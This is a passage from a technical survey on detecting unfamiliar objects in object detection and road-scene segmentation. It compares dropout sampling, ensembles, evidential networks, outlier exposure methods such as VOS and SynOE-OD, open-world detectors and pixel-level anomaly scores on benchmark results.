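| 10 dropout passes, set to match the F1 of one pass | 0.220 | 8,225 |
| 10 dropout passes, at best F1 | 0.270 | 20,991 |
| 42 dropout passes, at best F1 | 0.309 | 32,034 |

Ten forward passes with dropout cut open-set errors by 55% at equal F1. An entropy test on a single pass without dropout removed 31% of the errors without lowering F1, so dropout sampling accounts for less than half of the reduction.

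In the last two rows, the threshold favours known objects. More passes raise recall by finding objects that a single pass misses, but they also produce more boxes on unfamiliar objects. With 42 passes at the best F1, the detector made 75% more open-set errors than the ordinary detector. Sampling therefore doesn't reduce open-set errors by itself, and its effect depends heavily on the threshold the user sets.

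A smaller test used 75 images from a robot on a university campus. In one image, the ordinary detector labelled a drinks shelf "refrigerator" four times. Filtering its single-pass detections by entropy removed both correct "person" detections but kept two of the false "refrigerator" detections. Dropout sampling with the same entropy threshold kept one correct "person" detection and removed all the false "refrigerator" detections.

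### How the matching rule changes the uncertainty

An IoU threshold of 0.95 is very strict. If two boxes have the same height and are both 100 pixels wide, shifting one sideways by 3 pixels lowers their IoU to 0.94 and puts them in separate groups. One object therefore often produces several groups, which also inflates the error counts above. Miller and colleagues accepted this because a threshold of 0.8 tended to merge boxes from different objects in cluttered scenes, and wrongly merged boxes are harder to fix later than extra groups.

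The grouping rule can create or hide disagreement. Suppose ten passes label the camel "horse" with 99% probability and ten label it "cow" with 99%, all with the same box. Grouping by position alone puts all twenty boxes together and gives a mutual information of 0.637. If the rule also requires matching labels, the boxes split into two unanimous groups of ten, each with a mutual information of 0.

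In *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) measured how much the way detections are grouped across dropout passes affects the results. They ran 20 passes through an SSD trained on PASCAL VOC and combined four grouping methods with several measures of similarity. Their main measure was the uncertainty error, which averages the share of correct detections that the uncertainty test rejects and the share of incorrect detections that it accepts. A test that cannot tell correct detections from incorrect ones scores 50%. Across the combinations, the lowest achievable uncertainty error varied by 3.3 percentage points and mAP by 5.3 points. Some grouping methods gave a lower mAP than the ordinary single-pass detector.

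The best grouping rule for uncertainty required an IoU of at least 0.95 and the same label. Its uncertainty error over all the test data was 17.5%, compared with 18.6% for grouping by position alone and 21.6% for the ordinary detector. This is surprising given the camel example, but Miller and colleagues explain that grouping by position alone can merge overlapping objects of different classes, which makes correct detections look uncertain. Their test also used the total entropy of each group, which stays high if the individual passes are unsure, even when they agree on the label.

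The kind of unfamiliar object had a larger effect than the grouping rule. With the best rule, the uncertainty error was 9.9% when the unfamiliar images showed underwater scenes and 17.8% when they were COCO photographs without any of the 20 known classes. A camel on a road is much more like the COCO photographs than the underwater scenes.

Grouping also averages over only the passes that produced a box, a weakness that no threshold fixes. If 3 of 20 passes label the camel a horse and the other 17 produce no box for it, the average includes only the three that agree. Miller and colleagues' earlier work partly addressed this by requiring at least three boxes per group, which slightly lowered open-set errors at a given F1 but also reduced the best F1. If no pass detects the camel, no group forms.

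### Dropout in newer detectors

*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper, applied the same idea to Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8x and the DETR-type detector RT-DETRx. It compared ordinary dropout with DropBlock, which removes patches of the feature grid, and with stochastic depth, which skips blocks of layers. The detectors were trained on the 80 COCO classes and then run on COCO-O, which shows those classes in bad weather and as paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, sketches and tattoos.

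With ordinary dropout, the average entropy of Faster R-CNN rose from 0.80 on COCO to 1.57 on tattoos, while mAP fell from 27% to 6%. For YOLOv8x, mAP fell from 50% to 16%, but entropy rose only from 0.0092 to 0.0112. The increase for RT-DETRx was similarly small. The paper attributes both to overconfidence.

Part of the difference comes from the formula. Faster R-CNN's probabilities add up to 1, so the paper computes one entropy across all classes. YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx score each class independently, so it computes an entropy for each class and averages the 80 values. If YOLOv8x were completely unsure about the one relevant class, giving it a score of 0.5 and the others almost 0, the average would be only 1/80, or 0.0125. Different detectors therefore can't share a single threshold, and a monitor built on this average would have to work within a very narrow range of values.

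COCO-O measures the response to covariate shift, since a tattoo of a horse is still labelled "horse". Entropy also rose in bad weather, from 0.80 to 1.10 for Faster R-CNN. A vehicle using this signal would get warnings about ordinary cars in snow, but the experiment does not show whether it would also get one about an unfamiliar object such as a camel.

The study tests one earlier claim about unfamiliar objects. Yelleni and colleagues preferred DropBlock to ordinary dropout because, in a few examples, it stopped errors such as labelling a loaf of bread "sheep". The 2026 comparison also found fewer false detections with DropBlock, but attributed this to the detector reporting fewer objects overall, including fewer of the real cars in a bad-weather image. The position of the dropout layers mattered too. In YOLOv8x, uncertainty ranked errors better with dropout in the last of the adapted layers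 than in the first (0.82 versus 0.73, where 1 is best).

### Passes per frame and cheaper substitutes

The time per frame grows in proportion to the number of passes. Miller and colleagues needed 0.05 seconds for one pass in 2017, so 10 passes took half a second and 42 took 2.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second and 29 metres in 2.1 seconds. Hardware has become much faster since then, but ten passes still take about ten times as long as one unless they run in parallel.

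Monte Carlo dropout needs to run the layers before the first dropout layer only once, because their output is the same on every pass. If those layers took 80% of the computation, ten passes would take 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as much computation as one. Separately trained networks share no layers, so an ensemble of five needs five full passes and five sets of weights in memory.

Researchers have therefore looked for single networks that provide the same information in one pass. Distance-aware networks are designed to keep dissimilar inputs apart in feature space, as in the two-sided condition that motivated SAFE, and to assign more uncertainty to inputs farther from the training examples. SNGP limits how much each layer can distort distances and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training data. DDU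 fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, much as the Mahalanobis score does, and treats low density at a new input as a sign of uncertainty.

Evidential networks output an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class instead of a probability. In the common version, called evidential deep learning (EDL), the probability and the uncertainty are

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k}(e_k + 1),$$

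where $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes and evidence of 49 for each, the prediction is 50/50 and $u$ is 0.02, which would describe the horse's legs in fog. With no evidence for either class, the prediction is still 50/50 but $u$ is 1, which would be the right answer for a camel. The difficulty is in training. Each training image comes with a class label, but nothing specifies the correct amount of evidence, and the network never has to learn that a camel should get none.

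Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared these methods on image classification, with ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. "Near" test images resemble the familiar ones more closely than "far" ones do. The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the methods.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
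| Single network | 77.7 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 78.8 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.3 | 78.0 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| SNGP | 75.2 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 88.4 |
| DDU | 68.1 | 79.8 | 89.9 | 93.5 |
| EDL | 73.5 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| PostNet | 54.7 | 56.4 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Both evidential methods did worse than the plain network in every column. PostNet, which derives its evidence from the density of training examples in the surrounding feature space, was barely better than chance on ImageNet. A relative of PostNet scored 25.6% and 22.0% on CIFAR-10, so it usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. It also ranked its ordinary errors poorly, so its training may have gone wrong. Hofman and colleagues regard the evidential results as support for earlier criticism that such models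 do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

Of the distance-based substitutes, SNGP never beat the plain network. DDU came close to the ensemble or beat it on CIFAR-10 but fell far behind on near-out-of-distribution images for ImageNet. Even the ensemble led by only 0.6 points there, less than the gain from temperature scaling, which divides one network's logits by a fitted constant. Any gain from Monte Carlo dropout was too small to justify its extra forward passes.

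The ImageNet comparison may understate how much an ensemble helps. The ensemble's networks all started from the same published weights and trained for another 20 epochs, so they were probably more alike than networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, where the networks were trained from scratch, the ensemble gained 2.9 points on near images.

### Does the signal fade as familiar data grow?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar objects. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right, and it shrinks as training data increase. With unlimited images of the known classes, only one setting of the weights would remain plausible, and epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input, including unfamiliar objects. A camel remains just as unfamiliar however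 many photographs of horses the model is trained on, so Li and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different things.

A calculation with two classes shows how fast the signal can fade. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance, across plausible models, of the difference between the two logits. For small $\sigma^2$, the approximation from Toure and Stephens becomes

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\, \sigma^2.$$

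In a simple model, $\sigma^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. Suppose the detector gives the camel $p = 0.88$ for "horse", and $\sigma^2 = 1$ after 1,000 examples. The mutual information is then about 0.05. After 100,000 examples it is about 0.0005, even with the same animal and the same $p$. A threshold fixed at 0.01 would flag the camel in the first case and accept it in the second.

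Li and colleagues tested the argument with a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, built on features from a network trained on ImageNet. They approximated the distribution over the classifier's weights with a bell curve. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection of unfamiliar objects got worse, approaching the performance of a single model with fixed weights. They also extended the conclusion to ensembles.

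The argument is convincing about the size of the signal but less convincing about ranking, because the mutual information of real horses shrinks as well. If the camel's value is ten times that of a typical horse and both fall a hundredfold, the camel still ranks higher and AUROC stays the same. A lower threshold would then restore the warning. The experiment doesn't settle whether the ranking changes, because Li and colleagues plot the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction. As the models become alike, that score must approach a single model's score, whatever happens to the ranking by mutual information.

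It is also uncertain whether large networks converge the way a linear classifier does. Unlimited photographs of horses and cows would determine what a network should output for those animals, but not necessarily what it outputs for camels. Networks that agree on every familiar image can therefore still disagree about camels. How much they disagree depends on their architecture and training, and no theorem guarantees that they will disagree enough to show that a camel is unfamiliar.

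On common image-classification tests, mutual information separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) compared measures of epistemic uncertainty derived from different loss functions and found that mutual information was the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the *probly* benchmark, a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes, reached an AUROC of 90.1% with mutual information and 79.9% with a measure based only on disagreement about the most likely class. Much of the useful signal therefore comes from networks that agree on the label but differ in how much probability they assign to it.

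On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, the ensemble's mutual information still reached an AUROC of 82.0% on far images, so the effect predicted by Li and colleagues has evidently not made it uninformative at that scale. But the AUROC was only 71.7% on the test set whose classes are easiest to confuse with the known ones, where separately trained networks are most likely to make the same mistake.

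## Training a detector with examples of unfamiliar objects

Separately trained networks can make the same mistake about an unfamiliar object, such as a camel, because nothing in their training penalised it. Outlier exposure also trains the network on stand-ins for unfamiliar objects, called outliers, and adds a loss term that penalises confident answers on them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed the method for images and text in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They reported that it also helped with kinds of anomaly that were missing from the training outliers.

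For a classifier with $K$ classes, a common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{k} \log p_k(\tilde{x}),$$

where $x$ is a familiar image of class $y$, $\tilde{x}$ is an outlier, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With three classes and $\lambda = 1$, equal probabilities on the outlier cost 1.10, while a confident 98/1/1 costs 3.08.

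The main difficulty is finding suitable outliers, which must be varied and must not belong to any known class. For a detector, they must also be individual objects rather than whole images, because a street photograph can contain both familiar cars and an unfamiliar camel.

### VOS: artificial features at the edge of each class

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis), which generates outliers as feature vectors while a Faster R-CNN trains, so it doesn't require collecting images of unfamiliar objects.

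VOS first models the features of familiar objects. For each class, it stores the most recent feature vectors (up to 1,000 for PASCAL VOC) from the layer just before the class outputs. It then uses these vectors to compute a mean $\mu_k$ for each class and one shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the same quantities as in the Mahalanobis score.

It then draws 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian distribution, $\mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma)$, and keeps only the least likely one for each class. Each vector $v$ that it keeps serves as a virtual outlier, an artificial object at the edge of a class such as "horse".

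The last layer of the detector turns $v$ into logits $z_k$, just as it does for a real object. VOS computes an energy from them, with a learned weight $w_k$ for each class, and a small network $\phi$ converts the energy into a probability that the object is familiar:

$$E = -\log \sum_k w_k e^{z_k}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\phi(E)}}.$$

The added loss is low when $p$ is high for real training objects and low for virtual outliers:

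$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[-\log(1 - p(v))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log p(x)\right].$$

If $\phi(E)$ is −1 for a virtual outlier, then $p$ is 0.73 and the outlier adds 1.31 to the loss. Once training has raised $\phi(E)$ to 2, $p$ is 0.12 and the outlier adds only 0.13. At test time, $p$ is the OOD score of each detected box.

Du and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 0.1. A weight of 0.5 cut the detector's mAP from about 49% to 36%. They added the loss only for the last third of training, because features from earlier in training do not separate the classes well enough to fit useful Gaussians.

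In Du and colleagues' own test with PASCAL VOC and COCO, VOS had an AUROC of 88.7% and the energy score had 83.7%, close to the values in the PLUM comparison. VOS did not reduce accuracy on the known classes (48.9% mAP against 48.7%). These were the best results for a detector at the time.

The careful placement of the outliers explains only part of the gain. When Du and colleagues replaced the virtual outliers with Gaussian noise, the AUROC was still 86.0%. Outlier exposure with real photographs from OpenImages gave 90.2%, slightly more than VOS.

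The geometry of high-dimensional feature space may explain why the placement of virtual outliers matters less than one might expect. With a single feature, the least likely of 10,000 draws lies almost 4 standard deviations from the mean, far from most of the others. With 1,024 independent features, small deviations add up, so a typical draw already lies about 32 standard deviations from the mean and the least likely one about 35. A virtual outlier is therefore only slightly more unusual than an ordinary draw. It also deviates in a random direction, so it is unlikely to differ from a horse in the particular ways that a camel does.

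Virtual outliers also enter the detector after its first stage, so they affect how it scores a box but do not directly train it to draw a box around an unfamiliar object.

### From artificial features to artificial images

Driving video can provide outliers closer to real objects. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes them from unlabelled things in the footage, such as billboards and street lights. For each labelled object, the method searches neighbouring frames for proposals with intermediate energy, which are probably neither known objects nor plain background. It averages their features, giving more weight to those least like the labelled object, and trains with almost the same loss as VOS. On BDD100K, its FPR95 was 10.9 points lower than that of the best earlier method tested.

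Image generators then made it possible to produce outliers as pictures. Du describes Dream-OOD, which samples unusual points in a space linked to class names and uses a diffusion model to turn them into whole images for training a classifier. *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) presents SyncOOD, which uses a text-to-image model to make outliers for training a small add-on network that checks a detector's boxes for unfamiliar objects. Like VOS, this network can check only the boxes that the detector draws.

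*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) introduces SynOE-OD, a method that adds unfamiliar objects to real street photographs and trains the detector to draw boxes around them. The detector has one extra class for everything unfamiliar. The added objects come from a list of 90 generated by ChatGPT, all of which would be unusual on a street, including giraffes, sofas and tyres. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints them over existing cars and other objects or onto empty road.

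The generator does not always produce the requested edit. It may paint another car instead of a penguin, or nothing at all. Ilyas and colleagues therefore checked every edit with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in text. If it found the penguin, they tightened the box around the penguin. If it found a car, they restored the original image. If it found nothing, they removed the box.

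The checks were essential. Without the tighter boxes, average precision (AP) for unfamiliar objects on one test set fell from 46.9% to 1.3%. This AP averages over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so loose boxes count as correct at few of them.

The final training set had 10,702 images from NuImages, a driving dataset, with 82,197 familiar objects and 15,604 artificial ones. The tests used real photographs, including RoadObstacle and LostAndFound, which mainly show small items lying on the road, and RoadAnomaly, which has web images of animals and other unusual objects. The next table compares SynOE-OD, applied to a DETR-type detector, with VOS and with an ordinary detector trained only on known classes. Each cell shows the share of unfamiliar objects found, followed by the number of false detections. For the ordinary detector, an unfamiliar object counts as found if any box is on it, whatever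 the box's label.

| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound | mAP, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 25.5% / 144 | 60.9% / 6,772 | 28.7% / 3,932 | 42.2% |
| VOS | 2.9% / 17 | 39.8% / 2,359 | 17.3% / 921 | 42.0% |
| SynOE-OD | 85.2% / 471 | 57.3% / 1,222 | 64.6% / 2,565 | 40.6% |

On RoadObstacle, SynOE-OD found 474 of 557 objects and VOS found 16. But SynOE-OD produced about one false detection for every object it found on RoadObstacle, and two for every object it found on LostAndFound. A car that braked for every detection would stop far too often.

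The largest versions of the method did even better. On OoDIS, a benchmark that includes RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly, the best AP scores were 57.6% and 29.4%. The strongest earlier method, a detector prompted with text, scored 48.5% and 22.7%.

Detection of known classes got slightly worse, mostly for the rare ones. AP fell by 1.2 points for cars and 0.9 for pedestrians, but by 3.5 for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers. Part of the loss comes from painting over some of the training examples. Using a quarter of the edited images instead of all of them raised mAP on the known classes from 38.7% to 40.0%, while AP on RoadObstacle fell only from 48.7% to 46.4%.

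Longer training improved detection of known classes but worsened detection of unfamiliar objects. Between the first and fourth pass through the data, mAP on known classes rose from about 34% to 41%, while AP on LostAndFound fell from 36.1% to 27.5%. A developer who decides when to stop training by accuracy on known classes would therefore get a detector that is worse at finding unfamiliar objects.

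### Suppressing boxes on unfamiliar objects

Outliers can also train a detector to do the opposite and return nothing. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) took this route in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*. They collected about 2,000 photographs of objects that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, using categories suggested by a language model. They then trained an existing YOLOv10 detector for another 20 passes on these images together with its original training data:

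$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{known}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{similar}}.$$

The second term counts every detection on the similar objects as an error, as if the image contained only background. This lowers the detector's objectness scores for such objects. Inference takes no longer because the architecture does not change.

Wu and colleagues counted detections on 1,000 photographs of near objects and 1,000 of far objects, after screening both sets for known classes. They treated zero as the ideal count. They also tried a filter that flags boxes by their nearest-neighbour score. The table shows the total number of boxes across both sets that still carry a known label.

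| Detector, known classes | Original | Filter only | Fine-tuned only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 |
| YOLOv10, PASCAL VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 |
| RT-DETR, PASCAL VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 |

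Fine-tuning and the filter together produced the headline result, a 91% reduction in false detections for YOLO on BDD100K. Fine-tuning alone achieved an 84% reduction, and the filter alone 46%. On PASCAL VOC, fine-tuning alone removed 48% to 67% of the false detections.

YOLO's mAP on BDD100K fell by about one percentage point. Wu and colleagues saw no clear loss on small or heavily hidden objects, but this is weak reassurance because the original detector's mAP was already only about 3% on small objects and 7% on hidden ones.

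Faster R-CNN needed an extra rule that discards a box whenever "background" scores higher than every known class. On BDD100K, the rule alone raised precision from 61% to 76% but lowered recall from 72% to 64%. Most of the discarded boxes were false detections, but some were real cars that were far away or partly hidden.

### When no box is worse than a wrong label

The filter and the fine-tuning both lower the count in the table, but they leave a vehicle with different information. A box flagged as unfamiliar still indicates that something is there, and that information is lost when the box is suppressed.

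For YOLO on BDD100K, the filter alone turns 633 of the 1,367 false detections into warnings and leaves 734 mislabelled. After fine-tuning, the filter issues only 91 warnings, 127 boxes stay mislabelled, and roughly 1,150 detections disappear. Fine-tuning therefore sharply reduces both mislabelling and the number of unfamiliar objects that the rest of the system could react to.

In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, their BDD100K detector often labelled horses "pedestrian". They fine-tuned it on 100 photographs of horses treated as background, and false pedestrians on 900 other horse photographs fell from over 1,000 to about 300. This is a clear success by their measure, but on a road, a car would probably brake for a horse labelled "pedestrian" and would have no reason to brake if the detector reported nothing.

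Ilyas and colleagues measured the same effect by removing the labels from 2,741 of the painted objects but leaving the objects in the training images, so that the detector treated them as background. AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0%. When they removed those objects from the images entirely, it fell only to 25.8%. Almost all of the drop in the first test therefore came from training the detector to ignore the objects.

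The evidence on VOS is mixed. Du and colleagues reported that a BDD100K detector trained with VOS drew 25% more boxes on unfamiliar objects in COCO photographs than an ordinary detector. In the street-scene comparison, a detector trained with VOS found far fewer. Some of the difference may be due to object size, since objects in COCO photographs are often large and those in RoadObstacle are mostly small and far away. The detectors in the street-scene comparison may also have differed in architecture.

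Suppression suits a program that counts cars or sorts photographs, where an unfamiliar object is just a distraction. It is unsafe as the only response to an obstacle in a vehicle's path. It could be useful in a vehicle if a separate component, such as a distance sensor, detects obstacles without classifying them.

### Objects unlike the training outliers

The unfamiliar objects that Wu and colleagues used for training all resembled known classes, and none belonged to the test categories. The training still reduced false detections on "far" objects, which don't resemble known classes. For YOLO on BDD100K, false detections fell by 81% on "near" objects, which do resemble known classes, and by 87% on far ones. RT-DETR on PASCAL VOC was an exception, with a smaller reduction on far objects (39%) than on near ones (58%).

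The choice of outliers had a fairly small effect. In a separate test on BDD100K, Wu and colleagues used a text model to pick outlier categories for each known class. Training on the closest categories reduced false detections on near objects from 770 to 143, and training on the most distant ones reduced them to 226. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the detector less likely to report any object, rather than from teaching it what particular outliers look like. The closest categories also reduced accuracy on known classes more, to an mAP of 24.6%, compared with 25.2% for the most distant ones.

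To test whether SynOE-OD depends on its list of objects, Ilyas and colleagues retrained without the 20 types that also occur in the test sets. With the smaller DETR-type detector, AP fell by at most 1.5 points, while removing 20 types that don't occur in the test sets lowered it by up to half a point. The detector therefore kept most of its performance without training on the exact kinds of object in the test sets. This is a limited test of novelty, though, because the remaining 70 types still included many animals and household items.

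Performance also depended on the setting. Every version of the detector stayed below 30% AP on RoadAnomaly, whose web images have unusual viewpoints and sometimes show whole flocks of sheep. The training images contained at most three painted objects each.

Some errors remain after both fine-tuning and filtering. In Wu and colleagues' examples, the detector labelled a white tiger cub as a cat, a monkey on grass as a bird, and a bear sculpture in clothes as a person. They attribute the monkey error to the grassy background, which the detector had learned to associate with birds.

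The evidence that training with outliers has limits is clearer in image classification. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with natural images as outliers. The network got better at detecting new classes in most test sets, but not in handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

The same training also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Li and colleagues explain that outlier exposure teaches a network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs, which can include known objects in unusual forms. Wu, Ilyas and their colleagues measured accuracy on known classes only with images from the datasets they had trained on, so the small losses they found do not rule out a larger loss on, for example, a car under heavy snow.

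## Finding objects that the detector ignores

A score attached to a detection gives no information about an object the detector missed. If the detector returns nothing for the camel, PLUM has no box to rank, and an ensemble whose members all return nothing shows no disagreement. Warning about a missed object requires a different output, such as boxes for objects of any kind, a score for every pixel, an estimate that something is missing, or a measurement of occupied space.

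### Detectors with a label for unknown objects

*Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) introduced open-world detection, which adds the label "unknown" to the known classes. *Open World Object Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the detector proposes boxes around anything that looks like an object, then labels each box with a known class or "unknown". People later annotate some of the unknown objects, and the detector learns them as new classes, ideally while still recognizing the old ones.

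The standard test introduces the 80 COCO classes in four steps. At each step, unknown recall is the fraction of objects from classes not yet introduced that get a box labelled "unknown" with sufficient overlap, usually an IoU of at least 0.5.

To keep the detector from learning unannotated objects as background, some open-world methods pick unannotated regions that look like objects, such as those with strong backbone responses, and train on them as "unknown". Others learn a general objectness from the known classes and rely on it to carry over to new ones. Early results were poor. OW-DETR, one of the first methods, found only 7.5% of the unfamiliar objects at the first step of the original benchmark.

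In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) investigated at which stage a detector loses unfamiliar objects. They started from a detector trained on randomly placed boxes, which labels each box with a known class or "not known", a label that also covers background. For 61% of the unfamiliar objects, the detector had a well-placed box with the right label but dropped it in the last step, which keeps only the top-scoring boxes, because background had scored higher on "not known". Inkawhich had instead traced many missed objects to the first stage, where proposals overfit to the known classes. Both findings may be right, since training on random boxes probably avoids much of that overfitting.

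NEST adds a small branch, the ranker, that predicts how well each box fits an object of any class. Its training target for box $i$ is $q_i$, the highest IoU between that box and any annotated object. The loss is the average error over the boxes that fit an annotated object well enough:

$$L = \operatorname{mean}\{\, |r_i - q_i| \; : \; q_i > \eta \,\},$$

where $r_i$ is the ranker's prediction and $\eta$ is a fixed threshold. If the ranker predicts 0.6 for a box whose true IoU is 0.8, the error for that box is 0.2. A box on an unannotated camel usually has an IoU near 0 with every annotated object, so the loss leaves it out instead of treating it as background. But the loss leaves out plain background for the same reason, so nothing directly trains the ranker to give an empty stretch of road a low score.

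The detector keeps the 100 boxes per image with the highest predicted IoU. Its unknown recall was between 29.8% and 43.5% across three benchmarks. The smallest gain over the best earlier method was about one percentage point (from 28.7% to 29.8%), and the largest was about 28 points (from 14.4% to 42.5%).

Some of this gain comes from labelling more boxes "unknown". *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out that a detector can raise its unknown recall simply by producing too many such boxes, so it limits detectors to 100 boxes per image. When Zhang and colleagues allowed their detector the same number of unknown boxes as each earlier method, it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unfamiliar objects.

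Even this detector missed more than half of the unfamiliar objects in every test. A limit of 100 boxes is also generous for a street scene. If an image has ten objects, as many as 90 boxes could be duplicates or false detections, and these would not lower recall.

The label "unknown" is of little help in planning a vehicle's path, since a camel may walk into the path and a fallen tree will not. NEST also assigns each unknown object to a broader category such as "animal". It models each known class as a bell-shaped distribution in feature space and builds the "animal" region from the distributions of the known animals. To determine how much wider than these distributions the region should be, it leaves out a known class such as giraffe during training and checks whether giraffes still fall in the "animal" region.

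This works only if the detector was trained on several members of the category. When Zhang and colleagues introduced the COCO classes in random order, 54% of the unfamiliar objects at the first step had no category more specific than "object". Similarly, a driving detector trained on no animals could not build an "animal" region for the camel.

### A score for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or building, to every pixel of an image. Anomaly segmentation also gives every pixel an OOD score, so it scores even objects that no box covers. The scores form a map of the image in which unfamiliar regions should stand out.

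Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, compared methods on two sets of road photographs. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, with 388 obstacles. Their version of LostAndFound has 1,043 images with 1,709 obstacles. The known classes are the 19 in Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes.

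The table gives three measures in percent. Average precision (AP) summarises how many of the flagged pixels belong to obstacles. FPR95 here is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, so lower is again better. The F1 score counts connected regions instead of pixels, so small and large obstacles carry equal weight.

| Method | Obstacle track: AP | FPR95 | F1 | LostAndFound: AP | FPR95 | F1 |
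|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 82.0 | 2.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.9 | 50.3 | 1.1 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 13.0 |
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 0.3 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| RbA, trained with outliers | 95.1 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |

Disagreement between the models in the ensemble performed far worse here than a single network's softmax score, although ensembles had a modest advantage in the image-classification tests.

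RbA uses Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes regions and gives each one a probability for every class. Adding up the regions that cover a pixel gives a score $q_k$ for each known class $k$, and RbA computes

$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_k \tanh(q_k).$$

RbA gives an anomaly score of −0.72 to a pixel with a class score of 0.9 for "road" and 0 for everything else. A camel pixel with only 0.1 for each of two classes gets −0.20, which is higher and therefore more anomalous. RbA flags pixels that have low scores for every known class, so it misses the camel if the network covers it with a region confidently labelled "person".

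PixOOD needs no outliers. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe its steps. It divides the image into small square patches and computes features for each patch with DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. For each known class $c$, it calculates a class score and the distance to the nearest of 1,000 stored prototypes, which are typical feature vectors of that class. It then compares this pair of numbers with the pairs from familiar patches:

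$$s = 1 - \max_c F_c.$$

Here $F_c$ is the share of familiar patches of class $c$ that fit the class no better than the new patch does. If a patch fits "road" better than only 3% of road patches do, and fits every other class even worse, its anomaly score is 0.97. PLUM similarly ranks boxes among familiar boxes.

Training with outliers also has a large effect in segmentation. With a DINOv2 backbone and a simple entropy score, Shoeb and colleagues raised AP on LostAndFound from 36.9% to 85.4% by training with COCO objects as outliers. Segmentation accuracy on the known classes fell by about two points.

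Most of these results depend on knowing where the road is, because the benchmarks score only pixels on the road. When de Martino and colleagues scored a small version of PixOOD on the whole LostAndFound image, AP fell from 87.5% to 0.20% and FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. An AP of 0.20% means that, on average, only about one in 500 flagged pixels belonged to an obstacle. Both scores worsened because the method also flagged large parts of the surroundings.

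A vehicle therefore needs a second network to outline the road, and that network can also make mistakes. If it leaves a camel standing on the road outside the outline, the system might discard the pixels that should trigger the warning. Shoeb and colleagues suggest that a system could reverse the order by first finding the road and then treating anything in the foreground as an obstacle. They consider it an open question which approach is more efficient.

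An FPR95 of 0.3% can still cause false alarms. If the road covers 500,000 pixels, the method would flag about 1,500 ordinary pixels per image, enough to form several small false obstacles. The benchmark removes predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, which hides some of these errors but can also remove correct detections of distant debris.

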